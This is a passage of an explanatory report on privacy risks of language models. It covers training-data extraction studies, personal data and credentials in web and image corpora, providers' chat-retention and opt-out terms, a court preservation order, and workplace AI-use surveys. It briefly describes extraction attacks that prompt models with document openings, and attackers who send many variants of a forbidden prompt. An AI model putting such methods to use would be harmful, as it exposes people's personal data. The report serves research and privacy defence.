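Attackers try to extract training text, while most users just want an answer. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the two situations on three open models:

- Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed English text;
- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on a mix of Danish and English;
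- OLMo 3 32B, trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web.

The researchers had every model's complete training data in a searchable index, so they could check directly whether each output was a copy instead of estimating it. They tested DFM Decoder against its English and Danish data separately, giving four pairs of model and dataset. For each pair, they collected about 10,000 outputs per type of prompt. They removed any ordinary-sentence prompt that appeared word for word in the training data, since it could have worked like an attack.

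| Prompt | Outputs that copied at least 50 tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences on subjects close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Openings of real training documents (deliberate extraction) | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times higher under deliberate extraction than with natural sentences. But when the models received no prompt, their recall matched or exceeded that under deliberate extraction in three of the four pairs. The difference was statistically significant only for OLMo 3, which produced the 41.4% figure.

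Much of the unprompted text was boilerplate. About half of the long matches from Comma were licences and code, and most of those from OLMo 3 were coding exercises and code. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers.

The low rates in the first two rows suggest that everyday questions rarely produce long copied passages, but they don't rule out frequent leaks of personal data. A name and a phone number together take up perhaps 15 tokens, so a model could reveal both in every answer without changing any figure in the table. Barmina and colleagues didn't search for personal data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models of all sizes repeat a significant amount of personal information from their pretraining data.

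Boilerplate can also be harmful, as with the plumber's repeated email signature, which includes a mobile number. Comma also reproduced text that occurs only once in its training data. It copied a long passage of such text in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% under deliberate extraction.

The unprompted results apply least to commercial chatbots, whose input always includes a user's message. All three models were also base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Barmina and colleagues say this training could raise or lower the rates.

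A deployed assistant often has retrieved documents in its input as well. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these documents reduce leaks, using 50,000 passages of web text and three open models trained to follow instructions. On average, adding a document before the start of a passage made the models less likely to complete it. But strongly memorized passages remained extractable whatever the document, and a few passages became extractable only after one was added. Retrieval is therefore not a dependable defence against leaks of memorized text.

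Their definition of "extractable" was generous, however. It included any 32-token ending with a probability above roughly one in nine million, and an attacker would need tens of millions of attempts to reliably see an ending near that threshold. They also had no matched controls, so some of the passages may have been predictable rather than memorized.

### Personal documents in a published image set

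An audit of a training set shows what a model could have memorized, while extraction tests find only what the model reveals. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. The dataset's creators filtered out sexual and toxic content and added software that blurs faces by default during download. People can also search for their own pictures and ask to have them removed, but only if they know the dataset exists.

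In April 2025, the auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. Among the remaining images, they found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

The auditors counted résumés more systematically. A keyword search found 3,634 candidate images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. For 168 of these, the auditors found a real person online who matched the document in at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. Scaling this up to the full collection gives between 136,000 and 200,000 documents. The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some and many real applicants have no public profile. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, the result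 of a background check or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The cleaning had no step for detecting documents, so it could only have caught them by accident.

Faces are a better test of the cleaning because the creators did try to hide them. In their own evaluation, the free face detector they chose found 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.8% for a commercial tool from Amazon. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's tool on 100,000 random images and checked by hand those where it found a face but the free detector had found none. They confirmed real human faces in 854 images. This implies that the whole collection contains between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces, not counting any that both tools missed.

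In the same 100,000 images, the free detector found faces in about 25,000, roughly 29 for every image it missed. A detector can therefore catch most faces and still leave 100 million images untouched. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise. But some of the missed images were clear portraits, and 52 of the 854 came with a name.

Blurring a face also leaves the rest of the file unchanged, including any location tags. About 102,000 images in the sample had these tags. The auditors re-examined 5,000 of those images and found that 28.6% had precise coordinates. About 6% of the images with coordinates also included a full name. A text-only model wouldn't train on these images, but a model that accepts images might.

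### Passwords and medical histories in web text

Many text datasets also start from Common Crawl. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which covers 2.67 billion web pages. The search used a tool made by Leon's company, Truffle Security, that recognises passwords and access keys by their format and checks whether they still work. It found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages. Of these credentials, 63% appeared on more than one page, and a single key appeared 57,029 times.

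This kind of repetition makes memorization more likely. But Common Crawl is an uncleaned archive, so the result shows what a cleaning step would need to remove. It doesn't show how much cleaning misses. The headline's claim about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, goes further than the evidence, because Leon didn't have access to the company's training set. DeepSeek may have removed some or all of the keys before training. Services can also cancel leaked passwords and keys, which isn't possible for most personal data, such as a diagnosis. Truffle Security worked with the affected services to cancel several thousand of them, after which it no longer matters whether a model memorized them.

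Cleaning can work very well on details with a fixed format. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) examines the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public web corpus whose creators replaced personal details with placeholders. In the sampled documents, 3.74% contained placeholders and only 0.009% still contained a real email address. At that rate, a corpus of 100 million documents would still have 9,000 containing a real address. The 0.009% rate covers only email addresses, which are among the easiest details to find.

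Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, searched 2.61 million Japanese web texts for information that Japanese law specially protects, such as a named person's illness, disability or criminal record. They first selected the 1.06 million texts that contained a person's name. Two small language models both flagged 2,373 of these, and a larger model, with some manual correction, confirmed that 1,216 contained such information. The largest groups were medical history (377 texts) and disability (316).

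The corpus probably contains more such texts than those 1,216, because the researchers wanted clean examples for training a classifier, not a complete count. One of the small models had flagged 72,262 texts on its own, and 11 of the 100 sampled were correct. That implies around 8,000 texts, or 0.3% of the corpus, though the small sample makes this a rough estimate.

The classifier they trained had precision and recall above 0.95 on test data in which a tenth of the texts were sensitive. A smaller share of its flags were correct in the real corpus because sensitive texts are far rarer there. This is the problem of rare items described in the first section.

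Few developers of open datasets try to remove medical or criminal histories. According to Minamoto and colleagues, Dolma's developers searched for personal data with pattern rules, and Common Corpus's developers used Presidio with extra rules. Neither method targeted such histories. The newer Dolma 3, on which OLMo 3 trained, has a language-model filter that may catch some of them, but its developers applied the filter only to certain parts of the data, such as PDF documents.

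Outsiders can discover such gaps only because these datasets are public. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclosed about 41 models from 17 families. It points out that naming Common Crawl as a source doesn't reveal which pages a developer selected or how it processed them. A person whose résumé is in CommonPool, or whose illness is described on a Japanese web page, therefore usually can't find out whether a particular commercial model was trained on it.

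## What providers' terms promise about user data

Providers publish terms on whether they train on users' conversations, who may read those conversations and how long they keep them. People can therefore learn more about how their own chats are used than about how web pages that describe them are used.

### Six developers' policies in 2025

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the terms for six consumer chatbots from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and added the documents linked from the sign-up and settings screens of new accounts, for a total of 28 documents. They sorted the passages by hand into categories based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), with some from European law and some new ones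 for model training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the evidence for Amazon was a notice in its chatbot. Only Microsoft said that it removed specific identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Important facts were often in help pages and product notices instead of the main policy, and working out OpenAI's practices required six documents.

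Some of the more detailed findings are less certain because King and colleagues' text and summary table disagree. They write that Google had no clear way to opt out, but the table lists one. They also write that every developer keeps some chats indefinitely, but the table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Ordinary users are unlikely to settle such points from the documents if trained researchers can't.

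While the study was under way, Anthropic joined the other five providers in training on users' chats by default. It had previously trained only on chats from users who opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records its August 2025 announcement that it would use chats unless people turned the setting off. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by October 8 to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

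The share of users who change these settings is unknown. King and colleagues expect that most won't, citing general research on defaults, but they have no opt-out rate for any chatbot. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google help pages don't give one either. Anthropic's pop-up probably made more people decide than a switch in a menu would, so a rate from one provider might not apply to another.

### What an opt-out changes

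Suppose Halina, the baker who asked about warfarin, opts out of training in ChatGPT. OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* not to train on her new conversations, but makes no such promise about her old ones. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to leave both old and new chats out of future training once a user turns off the training setting. But the chats stay in training runs already in progress and in finished models, whose weights an opt-out can't change.

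If Halina later clicks thumbs-down on the answer about ibuprofen, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation, including her doctor's name. Anthropic makes the same exception. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google can collect even more with feedback, including the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any uploads and connected-app data in them. People are most likely to click these buttons when an answer is wrong, and may not expect to share more than that answer.

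Safety work is another exception. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says the company may train on sessions in Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programmes for sensitive work, whatever the user's setting. The same page lists separate controls for voice conversations and for the working environments of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a user who changes only the main setting could miss them.

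Opting out of training doesn't end human review. OpenAI still lets authorised staff and contractors read chats to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters. Google uses human reviewers for safety even when a user has turned off Keep activity, the setting that controls training. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting the account history doesn't delete the reviewed copies. Google keeps those copies for up to three years.

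Opting out doesn't delete anything in ChatGPT either. Halina has to delete her chats separately, and links she has shared to chats have their own control. OpenAI then erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from her account. The last exception could matter to her, because a chat about the only bakery in Port Ellary may identify her even without her name.

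Opting out of training disables more features with some providers than with others. ChatGPT users who opt out keep their chat history, but Gemini users who turn off Keep activity lose the history of future chats and the connection to Google Workspace, so the assistant can no longer search their email. All three companies also offer temporary or incognito chats that they don't train on, which may suit someone who only occasionally asks a medical question.

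### The terms side by side

Meta's terms depend on where the user lives. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train its AI on EU users' conversations with its assistant and on adults' public posts, and that users could object through a form. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out. A year later, PolitiFact, a US fact-checking outlet, still found that people who post publicly and use the chatbot had no way to opt out.

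The date column shows when each provider's terms applied or were last updated, where known.

| Provider and account | Training on chats by default | How to refuse | How long chats are kept | Main exceptions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Feedback; Daybreak sessions; security and legal needs | November–December 2026 |
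| OpenAI, business and API | No | No action needed | Administrators decide for Enterprise and Edu; API logs 30 days | Feedback from API customers who choose to share it; legal needs | Training: December 2026; retention: June 2025 |
| Anthropic, personal | Yes, unless the user refuses | Turn off the model-improvement setting | Up to 30 days after deletion; training copies up to 5 years | Feedback 5 years; flagged chats 2 years and their safety scores 7 years | Default: August 2025; other terms undated, latest policy change July 2026 |
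| Anthropic, business and API | No | No action needed | API data up to 30 days | Feedback; misuse; legal needs; longer storage chosen by the customer | API terms: December 2026; deletion terms undated |
| Google, personal | Yes | Turn off Keep activity | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours with the setting off | Feedback and reviewed chats up to 3 years; safety review | October 2026; default: May 2025 |
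| Google, work or school | Separate terms may apply | Depends on those terms | Depends on those terms | Depends on those terms | October 2026 |
| Meta, personal | Yes | Objection form in the EU; opt-out also available in Brazil; none reported in other countries | No fixed period | Private messages excluded unless someone shares them with Meta's AI | EU terms: April 2025, updated March 2026; Brazil: November 2024; US: November 2025; retention: May 2025 |

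For personal accounts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now broadly follow OWASP's 2023 advice to explain how they use data and offer an opt-out. There are exceptions that few users will know about. Meta offers an opt-out only in some places.

The providers promise much less about cleaning the chats they do train on. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Meta says its processing may include removing identifying details from certain data. Neither gives a recall figure, so users can't tell whether the cleaning works as well as the scrubbers that caught every email address or only as well as the ones that missed more than a third of locations.

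### Business accounts and zero retention

King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which businesses get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it. The default protects an insurer only while its staff use the company's account. If a claims handler pastes a file into a personal account, the consumer terms apply, whatever the employer's rules are.

The feedback exception also exists in business products. A single employee who rates an answer can release the conversation for training, although Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains how administrators can switch off the feedback buttons for the whole organisation. Switching them off is sensible for a company that handles medical or legal files.

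Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. Despite the name, the provider can still keep some data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions for flagged content, legal holds and certain features, including stored files and code execution. Anthropic also keeps the results of its automated safety checks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

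From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero retention for older ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to the fact that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. A system that deletes each request immediately would have trouble recognising the pattern. Anthropic promised that staff could read the stored text only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and that it would log every access.

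OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero retention for its frontier models in August and previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. By December, Anthropic had a comparable option for eligible organisations, with the safety data going to the customer's storage. A hospital that chose a provider in 2025 for its zero-retention terms could therefore have found in mid-2026 that those terms didn't cover the newest models, and a few months later that they might cover them again.

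### A court order against deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, in case it contained evidence. The order immediately prevented OpenAI from keeping its 30-day deletion promise to most users. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers, except those with zero retention, whose prompts OpenAI never stored. It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers.

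OpenAI appealed, but a district judge affirmed the order on June 26, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). The parties later agreed to end the order, and from September 26 OpenAI could delete chats normally again. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported. It also had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged, according to Willison (2025).

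The Times also asked for users' chats, originally 120 million of them according to The Decoder (2025), or 1.4 billion according to OpenAI. The court settled on 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats. District Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s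 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats and a protective order restricted their use. The restrictions are the more convincing reason, since only the Times' outside lawyers and their consultants were supposed to see the chats. Experiments described earlier found that cleaned text often still identifies people, and OpenAI doesn't report how much its cleaning missed. If it left an identifying detail in 1% of the chats, 200,000 people could be affected, assuming one chat each.

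Opting out of training does not protect users here, since nothing in OpenAI's description of the sample excludes people who had opted out. Early deletion does protect them, because a chat deleted at the start of 2024 would normally have been gone long before the preservation order. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made the same point about providers in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, arguing that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it for less time.

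### What data protection law adds

A provider can't remove people's legal rights by rewriting its terms. The CCPA gives Californians the right to see, correct and delete their personal information, but it excludes most information that is already public. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers public information and requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. For training, Google relies on "legitimate interests", meaning it claims to have a good reason that isn't outweighed by people's own interests. King and colleagues found that every developer whose policies mentioned the GDPR made the same claim. Users may object to such processing, which helps explain why Meta has an objection form in Europe.

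It is harder to say whether these rights apply to a finished model. If a model contains personal data, a person might be able to demand its removal from the weights. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concluded that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions:

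- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set is insignificant;
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Both conditions are assessed against all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support its case with records of how it selected and cleaned the data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks, including membership inference. Scrubbing alone might not be enough, since it did little against membership inference in the GPT-2 experiments.

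The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant". One could be based on the extraction studies, which can estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. A phone number that appears once in a hundred answers is clearly a problem and a passage that would almost never come out is not, but regulators would have to decide the cases in between.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in Germany refused a consumer organisation's urgent request to stop Meta from training on public posts. The court accepted in a preliminary assessment that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, but did not settle whether the resulting model is anonymous.

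### Promises and practice

Regulators and customers can hold a company to the commitments in its policy, but the policy doesn't show whether the company complies. For instance, OpenAI writes that it logs all staff access to chats, but outsiders can't see the logs. A policy may also omit things the company does. King and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may remove phone numbers even if its policy doesn't mention it.

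Evidence of how providers actually handle user data has to come from sources other than their terms. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they regularly saw information that identified users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. Regulators can demand internal records and impose penalties. The US Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete improperly used personal data and the algorithms built with it, but by the time of the study it had taken no such action against a large LLM developer.

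A user could in principle test a training opt-out by typing a long, unusual sentence they invented into several opted-out chats and later checking whether a new model can complete it. If the model completes it exactly, the provider has probably trained on the chats. A failure to complete it proves little, because models don't reproduce most of the text they train on. The earlier extraction studies looked for web text and books, so they don't show how often commercial models leak their users' chats or whether opting out makes a difference.

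## Surveys and monitoring of how people follow workplace AI rules

A company can't check whether a chatbot provider keeps its promises about stored conversations, but it can influence what its own staff send. Evidence on whether staff follow workplace AI rules comes mainly from surveys and monitoring software. Surveys rely on people admitting what they did, and monitoring software records only activity on devices and networks the employer controls.

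### From a written rule to an approved tool

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer is about to paste a customer's medical letter into a free ChatGPT account to get a summary. The insurer has six ways to prevent this or respond to it:

1. A written rule forbids putting customer data into public chatbots.
2. Training explains the reason for the rule and what it covers, for example that the letter is still medical data after someone deletes the name.
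3. A warning appears when the handler pastes the letter, but the handler can ignore it.
4. Logging records the event. The letter still leaves the company, but a manager can follow it up.
5. Blocking stops the message or closes off the whole site.
6. An approved tool, such as a company chatbot account under business terms, gives the handler a permitted way to get the summary.

Warnings, logging and blocking usually depend on data loss prevention (DLP) software. A browser extension or a program on the company network checks text before it reaches the chatbot, by searching for patterns such as card numbers or using a language model to assess the content. The software also has to identify which account is in use, because personal and company accounts may share the same website. It can't monitor what employees enter on their own phones.

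Many employers don't even have a written rule. The largest survey on the subject is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covers 47 countries and, according to Melbourne Business School, more than 32,000 workers. Of those workers, 34% said their organisation had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, 6% said it had a ban, 41% said it had neither, and 19% didn't know. KPMG helped fund the study and advises companies on AI, but the university team ran it independently.

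Training and technical enforcement are also patchy. ASIS International reports that 58% of AI users in a 2025–26 survey had received no training on AI's security or privacy risks. The National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe ran the survey, which covered 6,500 people in seven countries. Netskope, which sells DLP software, found in its 2026 Cloud and Threat Report that half of organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps.

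Around early 2024, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, a third of them in IT (*Chat First, Worry Later*, 2026). Among the 103 who knew of a workplace policy, 47 had to remove identifying details from their prompts and 43 were forbidden to enter personal information. Only 12 needed training before they could use AI tools.

Nirschl and colleagues also gave all respondents 11 true-or-false questions about how ChatGPT handles data. Scores were low overall but higher among people whose workplaces had a policy. They conclude that policies improve knowledge, but they surveyed people only once, and companies that write policies may employ more people who already know about privacy.

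### What employees admit to

In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 48% of employees who use AI at work said they had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer information, to a public AI tool. This figure includes the 14% who said they had done so only rarely. Because 27% of employees never use AI at work, the uploaders make up about 35% of all employees.

The survey report calls this information sensitive, but the question was only about company information, so someone who pasted a published price list could truthfully have said yes. The result could also be too low, since people may not admit to breaking rules even in an anonymous survey.

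In the same survey, 61% had also avoided revealing when they used AI. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. These answers could include people who didn't tell a client that a chatbot had polished an email, so they don't necessarily mean that people were hiding their AI use from the IT department. In the Melbourne study, 56% of AI users had used an AI tool without knowing whether it was allowed.

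Several surveys from 2026 report similar behaviour, but their figures depend heavily on the wording:

- In a survey for the software company PagerDuty, two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. Some 43% had entered emails or other work data into public tools.
- Okta, which sells software for managing employees' accounts, says that 52% of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.
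- Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries and found that up to a third use AI without oversight from IT, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

A tool can be unapproved without being banned, and an employee may not know what the IT department oversees. The companies behind these surveys also sell technology to employers. Because the survey questions differ from those in the Melbourne study, the results can't show whether behaviour has changed since then.

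Employers don't always punish violations they discover. In the PagerDuty survey, more than half of cases ended in informal guidance, and 48% led to formal discipline, according to Digital Today.

### What monitoring software records

Monitoring does not rely on people to remember or admit what they did, but most of the published data come from companies that sell the monitoring. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) covers 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads from US and UK companies that use Harmonic's software. The software detected 579,113 pieces of sensitive data, or about 2.6 for every 100 prompts and uploads.

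Code made up 26.5% of the detections, legal text 22.3%, and material about mergers and acquisitions 12.6%. Passwords and access keys made up only 1%, though a single key can give access to a whole system.

These categories describe a prompt's topic but don't show whether it contains a secret. Harmonic Security acknowledges that a short piece of code may be routine and that employers need to distinguish public legal research from confidential cases. It doesn't report how many of its detections were harmless, or its recall or false-positive rate. Code is a particular concern because it was much harder to clean than ordinary personal details in redaction tests by Agyemang and colleagues.

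Harmonic Security's earlier reports give quite different figures. In late 2024, 8.5% of prompts posed a potential risk, according to Campus Technology (2025). For the second quarter of 2025, the company classed 4.37% of prompts and 22% of files as sensitive. The share of sensitive files rose to 26.4% in the next quarter, and the company said organisations were leaking data "at an accelerating rate".

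The fall in the share of prompts containing sensitive data doesn't prove that employees became more careful, because the kinds of data detected also changed. Code and access keys made up 5.6% of sensitive prompts in late 2024, but in Harmonic Security's broader count for 2025, code alone made up about 30% of detections. Customer data made up 45.8% in late 2024 but wasn't among the five largest categories a year later. Changes in Harmonic's customers, the tools covered or the detection method more likely explain these differences than a rapid change in what people paste. For example, the 2025 data include 4.1 million prompts to translation tools, only about 0.3% of which contained sensitive data.

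Netskope counts violations of each customer's own data rules, so an organisation with no rules would have no violations, however much its staff uploaded. The average organisation had 223 violations a month, committed by about 3% of its AI users. Source code accounted for 42% of violations and regulated data, such as health or financial records, for 32%.

Over the year to October 2025, violations doubled while the number of prompts grew sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope suggests that many leaks go undetected. Newer users may also ask a larger share of harmless questions, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

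### Personal and company accounts

The terms for business AI accounts protect chats better by default than those for personal accounts. Estimates of how much workplace AI use goes through personal accounts vary widely.

Two companies besides Netskope and Harmonic Security have published monitoring figures. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, included some in its 2026 breach report, which National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) gives a figure from Akamai, which has bought a company that sells browser monitoring. The research firm Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026, according to Dynamic Business.

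| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Share involving personal accounts or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Netskope | People using AI apps at work | 47%, down from 78% a year earlier |
| Verizon | People using AI on company devices | 67% |
| Akamai | Workplace AI conversations | Nearly half |
| Harmonic Security | Sensitive data detected in 2025 | 16.9% |
| Gartner | Surveyed employees who have company AI tools | 88% |

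The first and last rows are the hardest to reconcile. Netskope found that 62% of AI users had company-managed accounts and 9% used both company and personal accounts, so only about one in seven people with a company account also used a personal one. Gartner's figure for a similar group is 88%. Part of the gap may come from use on phones and home computers, which employees can report in a survey but network monitoring can't detect. Gartner may also have counted people who used a personal tool only once or twice.

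Although Netskope's percentage fell, the number of people using personal AI apps rose, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same year. If a company went from 100 AI users to 300, the number using personal apps would have risen from 78 to 141.

In *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026), Harmonic Security used a language model to classify 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions and found that 64.5% of activity on personal accounts was for business. This figure doesn't show what share of all work happens in personal accounts, so it doesn't support the company's conclusion that employers who govern only company accounts cover a minority of the work. The analysis measured time, so it also doesn't show how much confidential material the sessions contained.

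### What people disclose in recorded chats

Academic researchers who study chat histories have no product to sell, but their studies mostly cover general chatbot use rather than work. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to look for personal information in participants' messages, and the model flagged 428,865 of them (34.5%). On average, 52.2% of a person's flagged messages were in the first half of their history. People therefore didn't become much more guarded with experience, and a single training session for new employees may not be enough.

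Personal identifiers made up only 2% of the flagged messages. Much of the rest was about subjects such as jobs, education, location and mental state. DLP software that looks for card numbers and email addresses would miss most of these disclosures, though an employer might have no reason to stop someone from mentioning their own degree.

People describe themselves as more cautious than users in the logs appear to be. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues in which 277 chatbot users reported how often they shared ten kinds of personal data. Reported sharing was low overall. Respondents commonly shared information about jobs and education, but rarely shared credentials, criminal records, religion or political views. The surveys and logs covered different people and categories, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. People may also not count mentioning their job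 as sharing personal data.

According to Nirschl and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed real ChatGPT histories and found that users revealed personal details about other people as well as themselves. For an employer, the disclosures about other people are more serious. Some users anonymised or falsified information to protect it.

### Tests of warnings and approved tools

The closest thing to an experiment on warnings is a very small study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). Ten computer science students did tasks such as summarising text and drafting emails on a copy of ChatGPT. The task materials contained names, addresses and other sensitive details, and the researchers didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

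In the first session, the students saw no warning and concentrated on the tasks with little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared when they tried to send certain personal details. It highlighted the details and offered to remove, generalise or replace them, but students could still send the original message. The students took more steps to protect the information with the panel, including some by hand.

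The results are encouraging, and the researchers alternated two sets of tasks, which rules out a difference in the tasks as the cause of the change. But every student saw the panel in the second session, so practice could explain part of it. The tasks also used invented data, and two sessions can't show whether the effect lasts.

The evidence on approved tools comes from comparisons that can't establish cause. Harmonic Security describes one organisation whose engineers used fifteen coding tools. The organisation gave them an approved one and installed software that raised an alert whenever someone pasted a password or key. Harmonic Security reports that exposure of credentials then fell to zero, but it doesn't name the organisation or say how many exposures there had been before. The organisation made both changes together, so the alerts alone might explain the fall.

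An approved tool can also increase the amount of data people send. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a study of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, found that in workplaces with no AI policy, 41% of workers used AI chatbots. Where employers encouraged chatbots and provided company tools, as many as 93% did. Employers may have bought tools because their staff were already keen, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference. But a company that replaces occasional use of personal accounts with daily use of a company account may send far more data to a provider, although under better terms.

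None of these studies randomly assigned employees to a ban, a warning or an approved tool and then measured how much company data leaked, so there is no good causal evidence on which of the three works best.

### The dispute over bans

Opponents of bans argue that employees keep using AI in secret. Gillespie told HR Grapevine (2025) that when employers prohibit generative AI, "people hide what they're doing." Her study seems to support this. Misuse such as uploading company data to public tools was most common among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI, at 67%. It was 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy.

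This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out everyone who obeyed the ban by not using AI. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees. At the one without a policy, 73 use AI and 33% of them misuse it, which is 24 people. At the one with a ban, only 30 use AI and 67% of them misuse it, which is 20 people. The ban would have reduced the number of people misusing AI even though the rate among AI users doubled. Companies may also have introduced bans because their staff were already uploading data. The misuse Gillespie and colleagues discuss also includes breaking the employer's AI rules, which is only possible where there are rules.

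The same survey contains some evidence that bans deter people from using AI. Among employees who never use AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools weren't approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees, a noticeable share given that only 6% reported a ban. However, some of the 4% may work where AI is unapproved but not banned.

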